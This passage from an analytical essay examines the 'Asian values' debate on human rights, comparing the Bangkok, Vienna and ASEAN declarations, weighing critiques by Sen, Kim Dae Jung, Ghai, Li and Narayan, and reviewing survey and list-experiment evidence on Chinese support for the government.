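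Neither declaration is a treaty, so no court could enforce the difference in word order. Still, HURIGHTS OSAKA's *1999 UN Workshop on Human Rights in Asia Pacific* (1999) records that representatives of Asian and Pacific governments recalled the clause on particularities in its Vienna form when they met in Bangkok again six years later.

### Southeast Asia's version of 2012

On 18 November 2012 the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose ten members then had some 600 million people, adopted a human rights declaration in Phnom Penh. Article 7 begins with language from the Vienna Declaration: human rights are universal and indivisible, and governments must treat them "on the same footing and with the same emphasis". The Vienna Declaration goes on to set out the duty of states to protect these rights, but Article 7 instead requires that they be considered in their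 regional and national context, which is much closer to the Bangkok Declaration.

| Text | Particularities | Duty of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, paragraph 8 | Consider rights with particularities and backgrounds in mind | None in this paragraph; paragraph 9 gives states "primary responsibility" |
| Vienna, paragraph 5 | Bear the same particularities and backgrounds in mind | Protect all rights "regardless of" political, economic and cultural systems |
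| ASEAN, Article 7 | Consider the "realisation" of rights in regional and national context, with a longer list of backgrounds in mind | None in this article; Article 6 gives states "primary responsibility" |

The most telling change in Article 7 is its longer list of backgrounds. The Bangkok and Vienna declarations mention historical, cultural and religious backgrounds, and Article 7 adds political, economic, legal and social ones. At Vienna, governments had accepted a duty to protect rights regardless of their political and economic systems, but the ASEAN governments now listed political and economic backgrounds as things to bear in mind. Under this wording, a one-party state could cite its party system, which describes how the country is ruled and need not reflect what anyone there values. However, Article 7 applies the backgrounds to the *realisation* of rights, which may mean only the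 pace and method of putting them into practice.

The articles on either side add qualifications. Article 6 requires people to balance their enjoyment of rights with "the performance of corresponding duties". Wilder Tayler, secretary-general of the International Commission of Jurists, a body of judges and lawyers, objected in HRonlinePH's *ASEAN* (2012) that this contradicts the idea of human rights. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration also mentions duties to the community, but it does not require people to balance their enjoyment of rights against them. Article 8 of the ASEAN declaration sets out the permitted limits on all the rights it contains. In the draft that Tayler and others criticised, the grounds for these limits included national security and public morality.

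A day after ASEAN adopted the declaration, 55 organisations rejected it as "a declaration of government powers disguised as a declaration of human rights". In a statement published by Article 19, *Civil Society Denounces Adoption of Flawed ASEAN Human Rights Declaration* (2012), they also objected that many articles make rights subject to national law, when the law should conform to the rights, and that the declaration omits freedom of association. The International Commission of Jurists (2013) later accused ASEAN of trying to undo the Vienna consensus. The accusation is fair about the duty clause, but it makes the consensus sound simpler than it was. The commission quotes paragraph 5 of the Vienna Declaration only from "it is the duty of States" onwards, leaving out the reference to particularities just before it.

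The governments answered with a second document, the Phnom Penh Statement, in which ASEAN (2012) leaders adopted the declaration and pledged to implement it in accordance with the Universal Declaration and the Vienna Declaration, among other instruments. The Philippine foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, had required such a pledge before he would join the consensus, according to the Philippine government's broadcaster, RTVM (2012). The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN Human Rights Declaration now and the road ahead* (2024) credits the proposal to Indonesia. Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, told reporters that the text was consistent with both older declarations and would help keep ASEAN "honest", VOA Khmer reported.

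The 55 organisations replied that the statement did little good while the general principles stayed as they were. UN News' *UN official welcomes ASEAN commitment to human rights* reports that Navi Pillay, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, welcomed the commitment but wanted ASEAN to keep any language below international standards out of a future binding convention. The statement seems more useful than the organisations allowed, because it restores Vienna's duty clause by reference. But it does not settle which text prevails when they conflict, so a government and its critics can each quote the text they prefer.

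Some officials have since read the 2012 ASEAN Human Rights Declaration in a way that favours rights. In *Interpretation of Articles 6, 7 & 8*, written in 2016 when he was Malaysia's representative on ASEAN's human rights commission, Bon argued that the drafters cannot have meant the limitations in Article 8 to cover every right, because international law already treated some rights as beyond suspension. He also argued that any reading must promote rights and not destroy them. It was the first such observation by a member of the commission, but his opinion does not bind the ten governments. By 2025 Bon chaired the commission, and in *Interventions by AICHR Chair Edmund Bon* (2025) he reported that it had finished negotiating a declaration on the right to a healthy environment, built on Article 28(f) of the 2012 declaration. So governments have used the 2012 declaration to extend a right, which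 its harshest critics did not expect, though a case such as the jailing of an editor would be a harder test of Articles 6 to 8.

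## Who may speak for a culture: objections to the argument and replies

In the Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* (1996), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that the people fighting over press freedom in Asia were mainly Asians with different interests and convictions, whose own lives and liberties were at issue. Governments tended to present the argument over Asian values as a quarrel between Asia and the West, which Sen thought misidentified the parties. Much of the best criticism of the official argument came from Asian writers. Their objections differed, and some seriously weaken one of the appeal's three claims but barely affect the others.

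### Emperors who argued for tolerance

The reigns of Ashoka and Akbar are evidence against the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia. In the third century BC, Ashoka ruled a larger Indian empire than any other Indian king, according to Sen's *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). Horrified by the slaughter in one of his own victories, he became a Buddhist and put up stone inscriptions across the country about good conduct and good government. In one of them he told his subjects that other people's sects deserve reverence, and that a man who disparages them injures his own. Akbar, the Mughal emperor from 1556 to 1605, ruled while the Inquisition was active in Europe. He ordered that nobody be interfered with on account of religion, and he allowed Hindus who had been forced to convert to Islam to return to their old faith.

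Sen breaks the modern idea of liberty into parts, including that personal freedom matters and that it matters equally for everyone, and looks for each part separately. Aristotle defended the first but left women and slaves out of the second. Kautilya, an Indian minister of the fourth century BC, similarly set heavy penalties for enslaving members of the upper classes but accepted the slavery of those who were already slaves. Sen does not call either man a democrat. On his account, Europe and Asia both had parts of the idea before the Enlightenment, but neither had all of it.

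He treats Confucius the same way. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius said to tell the prince the truth even if it gave offence. Confucius also thought that a son should cover up for a father who had stolen a sheep. Official accounts of Asian values usually list loyalty to family and obedience to the state together, but in this case the son has to choose between them.

One can object that Sen is selective too. Sen himself reports that Akbar wanted a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover returned to her father's family by force, and that Akbar's great-grandson Aurangzeb was notoriously intolerant. An emperor can also withdraw the tolerance he grants, so his subjects do not hold it as a right against him. Sen can accept all of this, because he needs to show only that the authoritarian reading is one selection among several. He does show this, which is enough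 to refute the claim that Asian traditions contain no case for freedom.

A defender can make the more modest claim that the traditions contain both strands but most Asians today give more weight to order. Sen's history does not refute this, because an edict from the third century BC is poor evidence of what Asians think now. Nor does Asia's diversity, since Sen allows that very different cultures may share a trait, such as greater support for elderly parents. But if the tradition contains arguments on both sides, a government minister who cites it in favour of obedience has chosen one side, and appealing to tradition does not explain that choice.

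Sen separately disputed the economic argument that political rights hold back growth. He reported that studies of many countries gave it no real support. Some found a weakly negative relation and others a strongly positive one, and he thought it hard to rule out that there was none. But he noted that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, whereas famine killed between 23 and 30 million people in China from 1958 to 1961. Newspapers and opposition parties make hunger embarrassing for a government. The philosopher Xiaorong Li, in *"Asian Values" and the Universality of Human Rights*, adds that the people whom a repressive state imprisons are often those who complained that it had failed to relieve poverty. These points seriously weaken the "subsistence first" argument, but they do not address restrictions that a government defends on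 other grounds, such as preventing race riots.

### Mencius in the opposition

Kim Dae Jung, South Korea's best-known dissident under military rule and its president from 1998, argued that the Confucian philosopher Mencius had anticipated John Locke by almost two thousand years. According to Mencius, heaven gives the king a mandate to govern for the people's good, and the people may overthrow him if he governs badly. Mencius ranked the people first, the country second and the king third, which is hard to reconcile with "nation before community and society above self". Kim also cited Tonghak, a Korean religion that taught that "man is heaven" and inspired nearly half a million peasants to revolt in 1894.

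Kim quoted the same Confucian maxim as Lee, which begins with cultivating oneself and ends with peace under heaven. Lee had used it to argue for leaving more to families, but Kim read it as a doctrine about the duties of rulers that gives government a large role. He added that Asian governments already meddled more in private life than Western ones. Korean households had to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings to receive government directives, and Singapore regulated chewing gum. Neither reading of the maxim is absurd, so quoting it cannot establish which man spoke for Confucianism.

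Against Kim, a lecture published by ICAS, a Korean-American institute, states that almost no scholar disputes that traditional Confucianism was undemocratic or anti-democratic. On this view, people are born with duties to a series of authorities, beginning with the family, and have no rights against them. This seems closer to the historical truth than Kim's account. Mencius made the people's welfare the purpose of government, but that is different from letting them choose their government, and he described no procedure short of revolt by which ordinary people could remove a bad king. Kim also overstated his case in places. He credited the Qin dynasty, whose laws were famously harsh, with treating everyone fairly, and he described the civil service examinations as equal opportunity while saying that those who sat them were aristocrats, a little over a tenth of the population.

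But Kim didn't need an ancient democracy, because one working example is enough to counter the claim that democracy does not suit societies like his. In his Nobel lecture of 2000, given after Korean voters had elected him, he said he had heard that claim throughout his decades of struggle, according to The Globalist's *Kim Dae Jung Speaks Out* (2000).

In 1994 Kim also predicted that democracy would be flourishing in Asia by 2025, but China, Vietnam and Laos are still one-party states, and Myanmar's army seized power in 2021. South Korea and Taiwan show that a Confucian inheritance does not prevent democracy, though it is evidently not enough to produce it. Kim's objection therefore defeats the claim that Asian culture is a fixed obstacle to democracy, but it leaves open how much weight an elected government should give to order. It also makes citing Mencius risky for an unelected government,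 because Mencius made a ruler's authority conditional on governing well.

### Communities that the state broke up

Both objections so far concern the past. The Kenyan constitutional lawyer Yash Ghai, who taught in Hong Kong, looked at what the governments were doing when he wrote *Human Rights and Governance* in the mid-1990s. He agreed with Asian governments that the meaning of rights depends on social and economic context, and he thought the West's record of slavery and colonial exploitation made its talk of universal rights hard to believe. But he objected to how these governments used the word "community".

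Officials treated "the community comes before the individual" as though it meant "the state comes before the citizen". Ghai argued that community and state are often opposed. A community lives by norms its members have worked out among themselves and enforce mostly by persuasion, while a state issues orders and uses police to enforce them. He then listed the harm Asian states had done to communities. Many had laws, inspired by British colonial legislation on societies, that gave officials pervasive control over private associations. They had destroyed communities in the name of development, and most refused to recognise that they had indigenous peoples at all. Their market policies did further damage.

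Suppose a government plans a dam that will flood a village. The village is clearly a community, with elders, customs and land held in common. To save itself, it needs to hold meetings, form an association with other villages and march on the provincial capital, all of which require the freedoms that officials dismissed as liberal and individualistic. Ghai's objection is therefore more than a charge of hypocrisy. If he is right, someone who really puts community first has a reason to want freedom of association. Li also argues that officials confused the community with the state, and adds that they equated the state with whoever was running it, so they treated criticism of the ruling party as an attack on the people.

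Ghai reports a reply from "thoughtful Asians" who accept many of these criticisms. They say that emphasizing rights breeds demands and confrontation, while emphasizing duties leads to accommodation and peace. On their account, the West protected citizens from the state so thoroughly that communities collapsed and people became afraid to walk about after dark. Ghai takes the reply seriously and says that duties can bind rulers too, as they did in the best Islamic and Confucian traditions. But he finds that in practice the people at the top of a hierarchy end up with the rights and those at the bottom with the duties. Singapore's Shared Values fit that description fairly well, since they mention only briefly what the government owes anyone.

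Governments can also reply, correctly, that roads, factories and markets break up villages everywhere, and that a state which failed its communities may still be right to value them. Ghai's objection therefore does not affect the claim of difference. It may even strengthen the claim of justification, because a standard that protects communities would also protect them from governments. But it does defeat the inference that a government has authority because the community is important. Ghai thought officials made this inference because their perspective answered to "the imperatives of control and confrontation with Western pretensions" (quoted in Kawamura, *Human Rights and the 'Asian' Perspective*, 1997).

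### Where an idea began

Sen and Kim answered one historical account with another, and a well-read defender of the argument could keep replying with more. Li avoids this dispute over history. She argues that the belief that a norm suits only the culture that produced it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. Numerals that came from India by way of the Arabs, for example, work just as well for Europeans.

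She separates three questions that people confuse when they ask whether human rights are universal: where the idea arose, where governments could put it into effect now, and whether it is valid. A country in a civil war may be unable to guarantee fair trials, but that does not make torture acceptable there. Much of the language about "particularities" in the Bangkok Declaration is appealing because nearly everyone agrees that conditions matter to the second question, and the drafters never had to say whether they were also answering the third.

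Li writes that nobody on either side of the debate thinks human rights have a universal origin. This isn't quite right, since Kim came close to thinking so. But her argument does not depend on this claim, and its great advantage is that it would hold even if every historical claim that Sen and Kim made were false. It also applies to their side, because appearing in Mencius or Locke does not make a principle right.

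Li proposes a conversation across cultures to establish whether rights are valid everywhere. The participants start from a few shared convictions, such as that slavery and genocide are wrong, and from basic rules of argument, such as avoiding inconsistency. Whatever survives their scrutiny counts as valid, though later scrutiny may overturn it. A religious believer could object that these rules already favour people who think scripture needs defending by argument. Li has no full answer to this objection, but her starting points are modest enough that few people would openly reject them.

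The negative half of her case seems close to decisive against the argument that a standard is unsuitable because it is Western, which was always an odd argument for governments that had adopted capitalism. It doesn't answer a defender like Kausikan, who had no objection to borrowing from the West. It also has no bearing on whether people's values differ, which is an empirical question.

### Who decides what counts as tradition

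Governments that embraced Western markets while rejecting Western liberties were doing what the Indian-born philosopher Uma Narayan calls "selective labelling". In *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures*, published by the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws, she describes how people with social power approve certain changes as consistent with preserving the culture and condemn others as a betrayal of it. Her example is excision, the cutting of girls' genitals. People may accept the loss of the other practices that once surrounded the rite, yet still present the rite itself as crucial to keeping the tradition alive.

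Fathers, priests and clan elders may do the labelling as well as officials, so this objection is wider than Ghai's. He treated communities mainly as victims of the state, though he also warned against romanticising them, and some of the worst abuses he listed reflected patriarchal custom. Even if a government stopped speaking for a village, the women there might therefore be no better represented.

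A defender may say that every living culture accepts some novelties and refuses others, and that somebody has to decide which. That is right, so labelling is not wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when the people a label harms cannot dispute it. If a woman can say in the village meeting or in print that her grandmother's generation did things differently, a label that survives has at least been challenged. Otherwise, its survival shows only who was in charge. Narayan's argument is weaker as a test of whether a particular label is true, because powerful people are sometimes right about their traditions.

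*Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, an article from 1998, criticises feminists who draw a sharp contrast between "Western" and "Third World" cultures, and argues that some forms of cultural relativism also treat cultures as having fixed essences. A foreign critic who blames "Asian culture" for what a ministry has done has accepted the ministry's account of the culture. Officials and their critics usually describe cultural difference as one set of values per civilisation, and this argument counts against that description. It does not show that there are no patterns to find, and researchers can survey how opinion is divided within a country without assuming that its culture has a fixed essence.

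### What people said when governments were not speaking for them

Five writers are a small group, however good their arguments, but two documents show that the official account also met organised opposition in the region. The first dates from March 1993, when some 240 people from 110 non-governmental organisations met in Bangkok just before the ministers did. According to Walsh, they represented women, workers, indigenous peoples and others. They declared that universal standards "are rooted in many cultures", and that people should not tolerate cultural practices that violate those standards, including practices that violate women's rights. They also held that all peoples have a right to self-determination, whereas the governments limited it to those under colonial or foreign rule. The UN issued the text in April as a conference document, the *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (1993).

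The governments vetoed only three of the 294 organisations that the UN had invited, and their drafting committee agreed to meet NGO representatives, which Walsh calls unprecedented in Asia. But they offered these groups little of the dialogue and consensus that the ministers' own declaration praised. Each group got one speech of at most five minutes, Singapore's delegation complained of their lack of "modesty", and Indonesia's warned them against activities based on political motives.

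The second document is the Asian Human Rights Charter, which its drafters called a "peoples' charter" and declared in Kwangju, South Korea, on 17 May 1998, eighteen years after soldiers killed large numbers of pro-democracy protesters there. The text, available as HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity* (1998), describes theories of Asian values as a "thin disguise" for authoritarianism. Its drafters wrote that Asian traditions stress common cultural identities, that these are a source of pride and security in times of rapid change, and that the enjoyment of rights depends on social, economic and cultural context. But they also called on Asians to get rid of features of their own cultures that conflict with universal principles, naming caste discrimination and the patriarchal family. They therefore accepted a claim of cultural difference but rejected both of the conclusions that governments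 usually draw from it.

The two documents are good evidence that Asians disputed their governments' account, but surveys are needed to show how many did. Neither text can be treated as the true voice of Asia. Nobody elected the 240 people in Bangkok, and the Charter's drafters claimed to express the aspirations of "the peoples of Asia", which is as large a claim of authority as any minister made. They demanded that every state abolish the death penalty, and it is far from obvious that most Asians agreed. Activists also disagreed with one another. Walsh reports that Chandra Muzaffar, who directed an independent organisation in Malaysia, accused some NGOs of betraying human rights by concentrating on civil and political rights alone.

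### Replies from outside government

Some scholars also argued for cultural difference, and probably did so better than ministers. By September 1995, the Carnegie Council's *Refocusing the Human Rights Debate in East Asia* (1995) listed papers by the Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan and the Canadian political theorist Daniel A. Bell alongside Ghai's. Chan, Charles Taylor and Inoue Tatsuo all wrote chapters for *The East Asian Challenge for Human Rights* (1999), which Bell edited with Joanne Bauer.

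Chan asks what human rights would look like if a Confucian had thought of them. The usual objection is that Confucians see people only as fathers, sons or subjects, and so cannot accept rights that people have simply as human beings. Chan answers with Mencius's example of a child about to fall into a well. Anyone who sees the child feels alarm, even if the child is a stranger's, so Confucian concern is not limited to personal relationships. He treats rights as a fallback. A husband and wife who get on well do not think about their rights against each other, and it would be a bad sign if they did. But a wife whose husband beats her needs rights to rely on when affection has failed.

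This account gives rights a somewhat different scope. Chan's Confucian values free speech because it corrects errors and restrains rulers, and so might protect pornography less than an American court does. Even then, a Confucian has reason to be cautious about restricting it, since, as Ghai observes, Confucius argued against relying on law and coercion. Chan's argument is a respectable claim of justification, but it is nearly useless to a censor because it protects criticism of the government most strongly.

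Bell goes further and defends some departures from liberal democracy itself. He argues that critics should learn how a local practice works before condemning it, and that some East Asian practices, such as the legal duty of adult children to support their parents, may be better than their Western counterparts. Ghai had ridiculed a Singaporean bill that let parents sue for maintenance, because a lawsuit would hardly restore family solidarity. One reply, based on Chan's idea of a fallback, is that the law exists for parents whose families have already failed them and who need the money more than the solidarity. Bell seems to be right on this point, and liberal democracies could pass such a law without becoming less liberal.

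His larger proposal is harder to accept. In *The China Model* (2015), Bell argues that voters neglect people who have no vote, including future generations, and he defends a system with local elections and top leaders chosen for ability and virtue. In China, the party whose leaders are up for selection decides what counts as ability and virtue. Bell recognises that such a system has a legitimacy problem and has suggested that a referendum might help. But if a referendum is needed to show that the Chinese people want to be governed this way, their culture is not enough evidence that they do. Kim made a similar point in 1994 about policies to protect people from the bad effects of economic change. He thought these policies would fail if governments imposed them without consent but could work after public debate.

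Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argues that people from different cultures can keep a common standard because they can agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why those norms are right. A liberal may oppose torture because it violates a person's autonomy, and a Thai Buddhist reformer because the Buddha taught non-violence. They can jointly demand that the police stop without either converting the other. Taylor asks for less than Li does, since she wants reasons that survive common scrutiny and he wants only a common conclusion. However, agreement may fail in unfamiliar cases, where people have to go back to their reasons and find that these support different conclusions. Still, Taylor's approach removes much of the motivation for the claim of justification, because a society can keep its own reasons without asking for a lower standard. The legal scholar Michael Davis (2011) takes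 a compatible view of institutions in *The Political Economy and Culture of Human Rights in East Asia*, arguing that democracy, the rule of law and human rights are in keeping with local traditions when people adapt them through local debate.

Inoue, a Japanese legal philosopher, criticised both sides. He argued that Europeans invented the picture of a communal, hierarchical Asia opposite an individualist West, and that the defenders of Asian values adopted it and merely reversed which side was good and which was bad. They also adopted state sovereignty, another European idea, while rejecting the human rights that developed alongside it to limit sovereigns' power. Sen makes a related point about the word "Orient", which names Asia for the direction in which Europeans saw the sun rise. Li's warning about origins applies here too, since a picture that Europeans invented could still be accurate.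 But Inoue also points to the religious and cultural diversity within Asian societies. He concludes that this diversity increases their need for liberal democracy, because people who differ so much need fair terms for living together.

### What is left of the three claims

| Objection | Claim of difference | Claim of justification | Claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen: Asian traditions also contain arguments for tolerance | Defeats "freedom is foreign to Asia"; a difference of emphasis survives | Survives, except where it rests on growth or subsistence | Weakened, because citing tradition involves a choice |
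| Kim: Confucian sources support popular rule | Defeats "democracy cannot work here" | Survives | Weakened for rulers who cite Confucius but hold no elections |
| Ghai: governments weakened real communities | Survives | Survives, and may protect communities from the state | Defeated where it rests on speaking for the community |
| Li: origin does not settle validity | Survives | Defeats "Western, therefore unsuitable" | Weakened, because a regime is not the community |
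| Narayan: powerful people decide what counts as tradition | Official descriptions become doubtful | Survives | Defeated where people cannot dispute the description |

Most of these objections do not apply to Kausikan's version of the argument, because it relies on elections more than on tradition. They apply most strongly to a government that describes its people's values, enforces that description and punishes those who dispute it.

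## What surveys found about the values of Asian publics

The claim that Asians hold different values is factual, so researchers can test it by asking people what they value. Few did so at the height of the debate. One was David Hitchcock, an American researcher, who in 1994 showed lists of values to about 100 people in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, China, Korea and Japan and asked which were "critically important". He also showed the lists to Americans. *Asian Values and Democracy in Asia* (Hitchcock, 1997) reported that 71 per cent of the East Asians chose an orderly society, compared with 11 per cent of the Americans. The figures for personal freedom were 32 and 82 per cent, and those for individual rights were 29 and 78 per cent.

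These gaps are large and fit Lee Kuan Yew's account of Asian societies fairly well. But Hitchcock's respondents were specialists and opinion leaders, about 14 to a country, and he asked them what people in their country valued rather than what they valued themselves. An editor in Jakarta who ticked "orderly society" was guessing about other Indonesians, and years of hearing ministers describe them may have shaped that guess. Hitchcock called his polling "very informal, unscientific" and remarked that the results had taken on a life of their own because so little else was available.

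Other answers did not match the official picture well. Both groups placed freedom of expression and official accountability among the top six social values, and neither rated obedience to parents highly. The respondents also rated personal freedom and individual rights as more important in North-East Asia than in South-East Asia, so even these guesses did not describe a single Asian outlook.

### Parents, bosses and authority

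Better evidence came from the World Values Survey, an academic project that asks ordinary people in many countries the same questions. Dalton and Ong (2004), in *Authority Orientations and Democratic Attitudes*, used its surveys from 1995 to 2002 to compare eight East Asian publics with those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They measured attitudes to authority with six questions. Three ask whether one should always love and respect one's parents whatever their faults, whether parents have a duty to do their best for their children, and whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The other three ask whether children should learn obedience, whether one should follow a superior's instructions at work even when one disagrees, and whether society needs greater respect for authority. People who gave at least four pro-authority answers counted as "high" on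 the index.

| Public | Always respect parents (%) | Follow instructions at work (%) | Want more respect for authority (%) | High on the index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78 | 66 | 74 | 71 |
| Australia | 74 | 49 | 73 | 57 |
| Japan | 73 | 29 | 5 | 7 |
| South Korea | 94 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Taiwan | 91 | 17 | 46 | 36 |
| China | 85 | 24 | 49 | 35 |
| Singapore | 94 | 26 | 53 | 69 |
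| Vietnam | 99 | 46 | 80 | 86 |

Dalton and Ong concluded that acceptance of authority does not differ sharply between the two regions. Averaged across countries, however, 90 per cent of the East Asians said that one should always respect one's parents, against 74 per cent of the Westerners, a difference in the direction Lee described. Outside the family the gap was reversed, with about 52 per cent of the Westerners saying they would follow a boss's instructions they disagreed with, against 28 per cent of the East Asians.

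The question about respect for authority is harder to interpret because it asks whether people want more of it. Dalton and Ong suggest that the Japanese may have said no because they thought authority already had enough respect. The question about following instructions at work doesn't have this problem, and no East Asian public was more willing than the Americans to follow them.

The wording of questions about the family also affects the answers. Dalton and Ong cite early results from another project, the East Asian Barometer, in which more than three-fifths of respondents in the average Asian country rejected statements about family hierarchy and loyalty. So most people may love their parents unconditionally without thinking that the family should come first or that its elders should give the orders.

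Dalton and Ong then tested whether deference makes people less democratic. They measured support for democracy by whether people approved of a democratic system and rejected rule by a strong leader, by experts or by the army. In the Western countries, the correlation between the authority index and support for democracy averaged −0.14, so deference accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in support. In East Asia it averaged −0.06. A society in which people defer to their parents could therefore still want elections. They reached the same conclusion in the published 2005 version, which covers six East Asian publics.

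*How East Asians View Democracy* (Nathan and Chu 2008) presents similar results from surveys in South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, Thailand, Mongolia, Japan, China and Hong Kong. According to a Carnegie Moscow Center summary of a discussion of East Asian survey results, support for democracy was not high across the region, but respondents decisively rejected strongman, military and expert rule. Defenders of Asian values can fairly cite the lukewarm support, but they would find it harder to explain why people who supposedly prefer strong government rejected its main forms.

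### Differences of degree, and how to measure them

In *The Asian Values Thesis Revisited*, Welzel (2011) compared Asian and Western populations on their support for liberal democracy and on what he calls emancipative values, roughly the weight people give to free choice and equal opportunity. He found that the populations differed only in degree. He also argued that modernisation was producing these values in Asia as it had in the West. In his account, education gives people more confidence in their own judgement, which leads them to value freedom more and then to want a political system that respects it.

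Eduard Bomhoff and Man-Li Gu objected to an index that Welzel had built earlier. According to their abstract, reproduced by Rudnev (2012) in *Welzel and critics*, acceptance of homosexuality is a core component of the index. In most of the world, people who accept homosexuality also tend to score high on the other components, but in East Asia they tend to score low. Adding the components together makes sense if people who score high on one usually score high on the others. If they usually score low on the others, two people with the same total may have little in common.

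Welzel answered in *The Myth of Asian Exceptionalism* that their results were inconclusive and that a proper analysis reversed them. Even if their objection were right and the index measured something else in East Asia, this would not support the Asian values argument, because the index could then show neither that Asians resemble Westerners nor that they differ.

The variation within Asia is harder to dispute. On Dalton and Ong's index, East Asian publics range from 7 per cent in Japan to 86 per cent in Vietnam, while the Western average is about 16 points higher than the Eastern one. Sen's argument that Asia is too diverse to have one set of values therefore holds for Asians today as well as for the emperors of the past.

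Differences within a country matter even more when a government wants to publish or enforce a list of values. In Singapore, 53 per cent of respondents said they wanted more respect for authority, and nearly half did not. Regional averages and phrases such as "Singaporeans believe" obscure this difference.

When Dalton and Ong held education and several other factors constant, older people in Japan and Singapore were somewhat more supportive of democracy than younger people, as they were in all four Western countries. In China and Vietnam, age made almost no difference. Welzel's account of modernisation might instead lead one to expect the strongest support among the young. Attitudes to authority had also not changed much in Japan or South Korea since the early 1980s, despite rapid economic change. A single survey cannot separate the effect of age from that of birth decade, so these figures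 are not a sound basis for predicting future attitudes. They do give a reason to ask which generation's values an official list describes, and whether anyone will revise the list after that generation has died.

### Answers given under a censor

These findings assume that people tell interviewers what they think. In the 2015 Asian Barometer, 86.7 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government and 63.7 per cent said they trusted local government. In the 2018 World Values Survey, the figure for the national government was 94.6 per cent. Harvard's Ash Center, which surveyed more than 31,000 Chinese citizens between 2003 and 2016, also found high and rising satisfaction with government, though The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* gives reasons to doubt that this satisfaction reflects the government's performance. According to China Leadership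 Monitor, scholars have surveyed political attitudes in China since the 1980s and still do, though the research climate has tightened under Xi Jinping.

Suppose a stranger asks a shopkeeper in Chengdu whether she supports Xi. She can safely say yes. She could probably say no without consequences too, but she can't be sure, and she gains nothing by being frank. If she says yes only because it is safer, political scientists call this preference falsification.

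She may also say yes and mean it, because her schoolbooks and newspapers have praised the leadership all her life and printed little criticism of it. The government has then helped form the opinion that it cites as evidence of its people's values. Asking the question differently cannot remove this second problem.

Fear affects answers to some questions more than others. Few people would worry about telling an interviewer whether they love their parents. Where fear does affect answers about authority, it presumably makes people sound more deferential than they are, so the low Chinese figures in Dalton and Ong's data are more convincing because they come from China. Vietnam was the only country where people who deferred to authority were clearly *more* likely to support democracy. One guess is that some respondents gave whatever answers sounded approved, which could include support for democracy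 because Vietnam's government also calls itself democratic.

Researchers have looked for signs of fear in several ways. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) describes a method that compares how often people decline to answer questions about the regime with how often they decline harmless political questions, since frightened people may prefer to say "don't know". It also mentions experiments in which Chinese respondents were no more likely to give politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. These experiments are limited evidence against fear, because respondents may assume that the party can see any survey, whoever runs it.

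### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion to the researcher as a group without any of them revealing it individually. It works like this:

1. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups, so that the groups should hold much the same opinions.
2. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". Each person reports only *how many* he agrees with, never which ones.
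3. The other group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership", and also reports only a number.
4. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second group's.

If each group has 100 people, the first might report 140 agreements in total and the second 210. Since the groups are alike, the extra 70 must come from the added statement, so about 70 per cent of people agree with it. If 95 per cent had agreed when asked directly, about 25 in every 100 would have been hiding their view. A person who answers "two" still doesn't reveal whether he agrees with the added statement.

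The protection fails for anyone who answers "four" or "zero", because those answers reveal that the person accepted or rejected every statement, including the one about Xi. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that seldom go together, so that few people accept or reject all of them.

Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in two online surveys in June and November 2020. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, matched to the Chinese census on age, gender, income and province. They published the results in *The China Quarterly*.

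| Statement | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| I would not protest, because I fear the consequences | 8% | Nearly 40% |

The 8 per cent is a share of only those who had already said they would not protest, so the figures in the last row are not strictly comparable. The article gives two figures for how much people overstated their support for the regime on average, 28.5 points and 25.5 points.

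When asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiment their support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. A conventional survey would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order and misreported the views of the people with most reason to be afraid. College graduates were more supportive than people with little schooling when they could answer indirectly. Carter and her colleagues suggest that the party's changes to the curriculum may have worked, or that graduates have done well in the job market.

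Other researchers have found less concealment. Wenfang Tang put list experiments into the World Values Survey in China and found a gap of about 4 points. Carter and her colleagues reply that his harmless statements were too easy to check, and that people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count on their fingers, which can reveal their answers. In *Support for government in China*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel compares three later studies, which found 62 per cent trust in national leaders, 66 per cent confidence in the national government and 77 per cent support for the central government. The questions and samples differ, so these are not repeated measurements of one number, but all three studies found majority support, at levels well below 90 per cent.

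Careless respondents may also have distorted the results. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. That difference of half a statement pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent, and all the Chinese estimates moved in that direction. But about six in ten respondents would have had to answer at random to bring support for Xi down from 94 per cent to 67, and the results barely changed when Carter and her colleagues left out inattentive people. Carelessness could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

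They regard their estimates of support as upper limits, because some people may have feared surveillance even while answering indirectly. That may be right, but careless answers would lower the estimates, so calling them upper limits is too confident. Probably about two-thirds of Chinese people supported Xi's leadership in 2020, and many of the rest pretended to.

### Majorities and authority

A defender of the Chinese government could welcome that reading. Two-thirds is more support than most elected leaders can hope for, and critics who assume that the whole population is secretly angry are wrong. The defender could also say, correctly, that the greater attachment to parents in most East Asian publics is a real cultural difference.

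Neither finding gives a government the authority to say what its people value. People can support a leader without endorsing a list of values, and none of these surveys included a question about whether officials should write such a list or penalise people who depart from it. The Chinese government also cannot appeal to elections, as Kausikan did, and many people who disagree with it are evidently reluctant to say so even to a pollster.

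## How an official list of values became a legal duty for chatbots in China

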